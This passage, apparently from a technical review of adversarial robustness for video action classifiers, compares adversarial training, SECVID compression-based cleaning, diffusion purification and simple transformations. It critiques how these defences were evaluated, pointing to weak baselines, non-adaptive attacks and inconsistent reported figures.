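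The baseline was probably not strong. Song and colleagues write that they followed an earlier method for images and used 16-frame inputs, but they don't give the training attack, its budget or the number of steps. Training lowered clean accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.2% for C3D on UCF-101 and from 87.6% to 87.3% for I3D, which suggests a mild attack. Lo and Patel's network lost 10.4 points on the same dataset with a budget of only 4/255.

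The U3D results also suggest that this baseline was not well trained, since a well-trained model would probably have scored much higher than 44.1% under U3D. U3D stays within 8/255, so a model trained on dense PGD with that budget should resist it better than it resists StyleFool, yet U3D did the most damage to the baseline. The clips were also made by attacking a different set of weights, which usually makes them less effective, as in Lo and Patel's transfer test.

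For the same reason, the table doesn't show how accurate an adversarially trained model would be if someone ran StyleFool against it directly. The attacker could query the model until it misclassified a restyled clip, so accuracy would presumably be lower than in the table.

### How SECVID cleans a clip

SECVID compresses each frame and rebuilds it, in the hope that the perturbation gets lost on the way. It has three parts:

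$$S = T(X+\delta), \qquad Y = Q(S), \qquad \hat X = R(Y)$$

The first network, T, turns a frame into a representation with four times as many channels, in which most values are close to zero. Q sorts these values into 1,024 clusters and replaces each value with the centre of its cluster. The second network, R, then rebuilds the frame and passes it to the classifier.

T and R train together on unaltered videos by minimising

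$$10^4 L_{\text{content}} + 10^4 L_{\text{temporal}} + L_{\text{pixel}} + \lVert S\rVert_1$$

The content loss compares the feature maps that an image network produces for the original and rebuilt frames. The temporal loss penalises flicker between neighbouring rebuilt frames. The pixel loss is the squared difference in colour values, and the last term pushes S towards zero. The program computes the clusters only after this training, so R is never trained on rounded values.

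The rounding can remove a perturbation completely, but it can also enlarge one. Suppose two cluster centres lie at 0.2 and 0.6. If an attack moves a value from 0.25 to 0.33, Q returns 0.2 both times and the change disappears. If it moves a value from 0.38 to 0.42, Q's output goes from 0.2 to 0.6, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.4. An attacker who knows the centres can look for values near the midpoint between two of them.

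On average, rounding raised SECVID's accuracy under attack by a relative 29.5%. The next table compares SECVID with other defences from the same experiment. ComDefend also compresses and rebuilds frames, and DiffPure cleans them with a diffusion model. The accuracy under attack is averaged over the five attacks and four settings above, and the last column is for I3D on UCF-101.

| Defence | Under attack | Clean, C3D on UCF-101 | Clean, I3D on UCF-101 | Time per video |
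|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.3% | 87.6% | 10.8 ms |
| Adversarial training | 55.6% | 76.2% | 87.3% | about 11 ms |
| OUDefend | 32.0% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 19.6 ms |
| ComDefend | 52.0% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 17.0 ms |
| DiffPure | 62.7% | 71.5% | 82.9% | 462.9 ms |
| SECVID | 88.2% | 73.7% | 85.2% | 18.3 ms |

SECVID needs no attacked videos and no change to the classifier, which is useful if the classifier belongs to someone else. However, it adds computation for every video, and on HMDB-51 it made classification about four times slower. Training the two networks on four graphics cards took 7.5 hours for UCF-101 and 15 hours for HMDB-51, and computing the clusters took roughly eight more hours.

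Some of the reported numbers need checking. SECVID's accuracy against untargeted StyleFool attacks on I3D with HMDB-51 is 83.0% in the main comparison but 100% in two later tables with the same settings.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. To clean a frame, DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then runs the model to remove the noise. Running the model explains why DiffPure takes 43 times as long as the bare classifier in the table. Cleaning frames one at a time can also introduce small differences between neighbouring frames that weren't in the original video.

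VideoPure, a newer method that Plinskiy and colleagues include in their benchmark software, adapts the idea to video. It runs the diffusion process backwards along a fixed path instead of adding random noise, and this keeps more of the video's structure. As it removes the noise, it adjusts the result of each step to keep the frames consistent.

The argument for diffusion is that one model can remove many kinds of perturbation, while adversarial training prepares a classifier mainly for the kinds it was trained on. Song and colleagues' results support this only partly. DiffPure's lead over adversarial training comes mostly from the U3D attack, where its accuracy is 68.3%, compared with 44.1% for adversarial training. Mean accuracy over the other attacks is 61.3% for DiffPure and 58.4% for adversarial training, a small difference given how weak the adversarially trained baseline seems to have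 been.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the cleaning

All five attacks used to test SECVID targeted a classifier without SECVID in front of it. Song and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the target's weights, but they tested no white-box attack because some published ones had no open code, although PGD would have been easy to run. They expect SECVID to withstand white-box attacks just as well, but none of their experiments supports this.

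They do include one test that they call adaptive, in which a square patch of random noise covers 5% of each frame. SECVID's accuracy in this test was between 72.0% and 89.3%. The patch may be hard for SECVID's compression to handle, but random noise doesn't exploit the weights of either network or the positions of the cluster centres.

Another experiment suggests that the attacks were weak against the defended system. Song and colleagues raised the attack budget from 8/255 to 64/255, a quarter of the colour range. Accuracy under untargeted Geo-Trap stayed at 100%, and under U3D it was 92.3% at both budgets. Since the attacks gained nothing from eight times the budget, they were almost certainly not aimed at the defended system.

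A proper test would run the attack through all three parts of SECVID. The rounding step has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, so the attacker would need a substitute gradient, like those that defeated a similar image defence in *Keep It Real*.

StyleFool clips are harder to clean because restyling leaves no faint noise to remove. Cao and colleagues found that ComDefend restored the correct label for 74% to 95% of clips from three attacks with bounded perturbations, but for only 34% to 53% of StyleFool clips. In their tests, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a clip and combines the answers, had less than 13% accuracy under StyleFool. SECVID's 85% is therefore surprisingly high, and repeating the experiment independently would be more useful here than another ablation.

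### Simple transformations in VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues also tested six simple transformations as defences and averaged the results over their models. I-FGSM is the iterative version of FGSM, and MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum. The attacks in the other two columns are named after the researchers who designed them.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | Zhang (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
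| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 6.8% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| Rotate | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| Shuffle frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 3.6% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% |

Rotation is the best of the six defences under all four attacks, but it leaves only 14.0% accuracy under I-FGSM. It gives 58.0% under the Korhonen attack, but at most 8.0% against an attacker who can choose among the four. The accuracies and attack success rates together imply that rotation also lowers accuracy on unaltered videos from about 74% to 69%. The median filter makes the classifiers slightly easier to fool.

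According to the paper, the attacks take a defence into account whenever it is differentiable or can be approximated, and the other results are marked as non-adaptive. The table has no such marks, and all six transformations are differentiable or easy to approximate, so the tests were probably adaptive. The figures for blurring and shuffling under I-FGSM fit this, since a perturbation computed without the defence would normally lose some of its effect.

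We can learn little from these results about stronger cleaning methods. The software also includes JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and two purification methods, VideoPure and FreqPure, but the table leaves out all four. The software doesn't include SECVID. The table is therefore good evidence against relying on a rotation or a blur, but the learned methods still need the same test.

### Noise, blur and other ordinary damage

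Poor lighting, camera shake or heavy compression can also damage videos without any attacker. Wang and colleagues tested three of their pre-activation ResNets on corrupted UCF-101 clips. The VFAT-WS model was more robust than those trained with single-step PGD or OUDefend. The paper shows these results only in a chart.

They also added random noise restricted to either fine or coarse detail. PGD training made the network more tolerant of fine noise than ordinary training did, but the most tolerant network was trained without attacks, on videos whose fine detail was shifted between frames. That network relied more on broad shapes, so it lost accuracy faster than the ordinarily trained one under a narrow band of coarse noise. It regained its advantage as the band widened.

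If ordinary damage to the video is the only concern, adversarial training is therefore an inefficient choice, and suitable augmentation may help more. The augmentation needs to be chosen with some care, because adding noise or corrupted clips to the training data often helps image classifiers but can reduce both clean accuracy and robustness to corruption in video classifiers.

Ordinary image degradation does not reliably stop an attack either. TARA's success rate stayed fairly stable under simulated changes in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. Strong blur reduced it, probably by smoothing away the texture's fine detail. Blurring every incoming video might therefore weaken attacks that use printed textures, but it did not make Plinskiy and colleagues' classifiers any more robust to I-FGSM.

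### When to train, clean or combine

Adversarial training is the safer choice when the attacker may obtain the weights, because it has at least been tested in that situation. It also adds nothing to the running time. Cleaning makes more sense when the classifier can't be retrained, or when attacks are likely to be prepared in advance by people who don't know about the cleaning step. SECVID's results apply to these prepared attacks, but shouldn't be applied to an upload filter that attackers can query repeatedly, because they can learn something about the cleaning step from each query.

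Combining the two sounds attractive, but only some combinations have been tried on video:

| Combination | Tests on video |
|---|---|
| PGD training with OUDefend's restoration block inside the network | White-box attacks, including AutoAttack |
| Cleaning generator trained together with the classifier (Kinfu and Vidal) | Attacks that ignore the generator |
| SECVID or diffusion cleaning before an adversarially trained classifier | None in these studies |
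| Rotation or resizing before an adversarially trained classifier | None in these studies |

The first combination has produced modest gains at best. In Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack results at 16/255, OUDefend never beat plain PGD training by as much as two points and sometimes did worse. Song and colleagues' low score for OUDefend may not count against the combination, because they list it as a defence that needs no adversarial data, whereas Lo and colleagues trained it on attacked videos.

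A sensible first experiment for the untested pairs is to train the classifier on cleaned clips, since every cleaning method slightly distorts unaltered video. The training attack should also run through the cleaning step, or the classifier will be trained on perturbations that never reach it in use. This would be extremely slow with DiffPure, but SECVID roughly doubles the time per pass on UCF-101, which is practical with a single-step attack.

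Restyled clips may need a separate defence. StyleFool uses many queries for its final perturbation, but the style transfer alone fooled C3D on more than half of the UCF-101 clips. A developer could restyle the training videos once, store the results and mix them into adversarial training. The stored clips wouldn't adapt to the model as it learns, so the finished classifier would still need to be tested against the full attack, with queries sent to the new weights.
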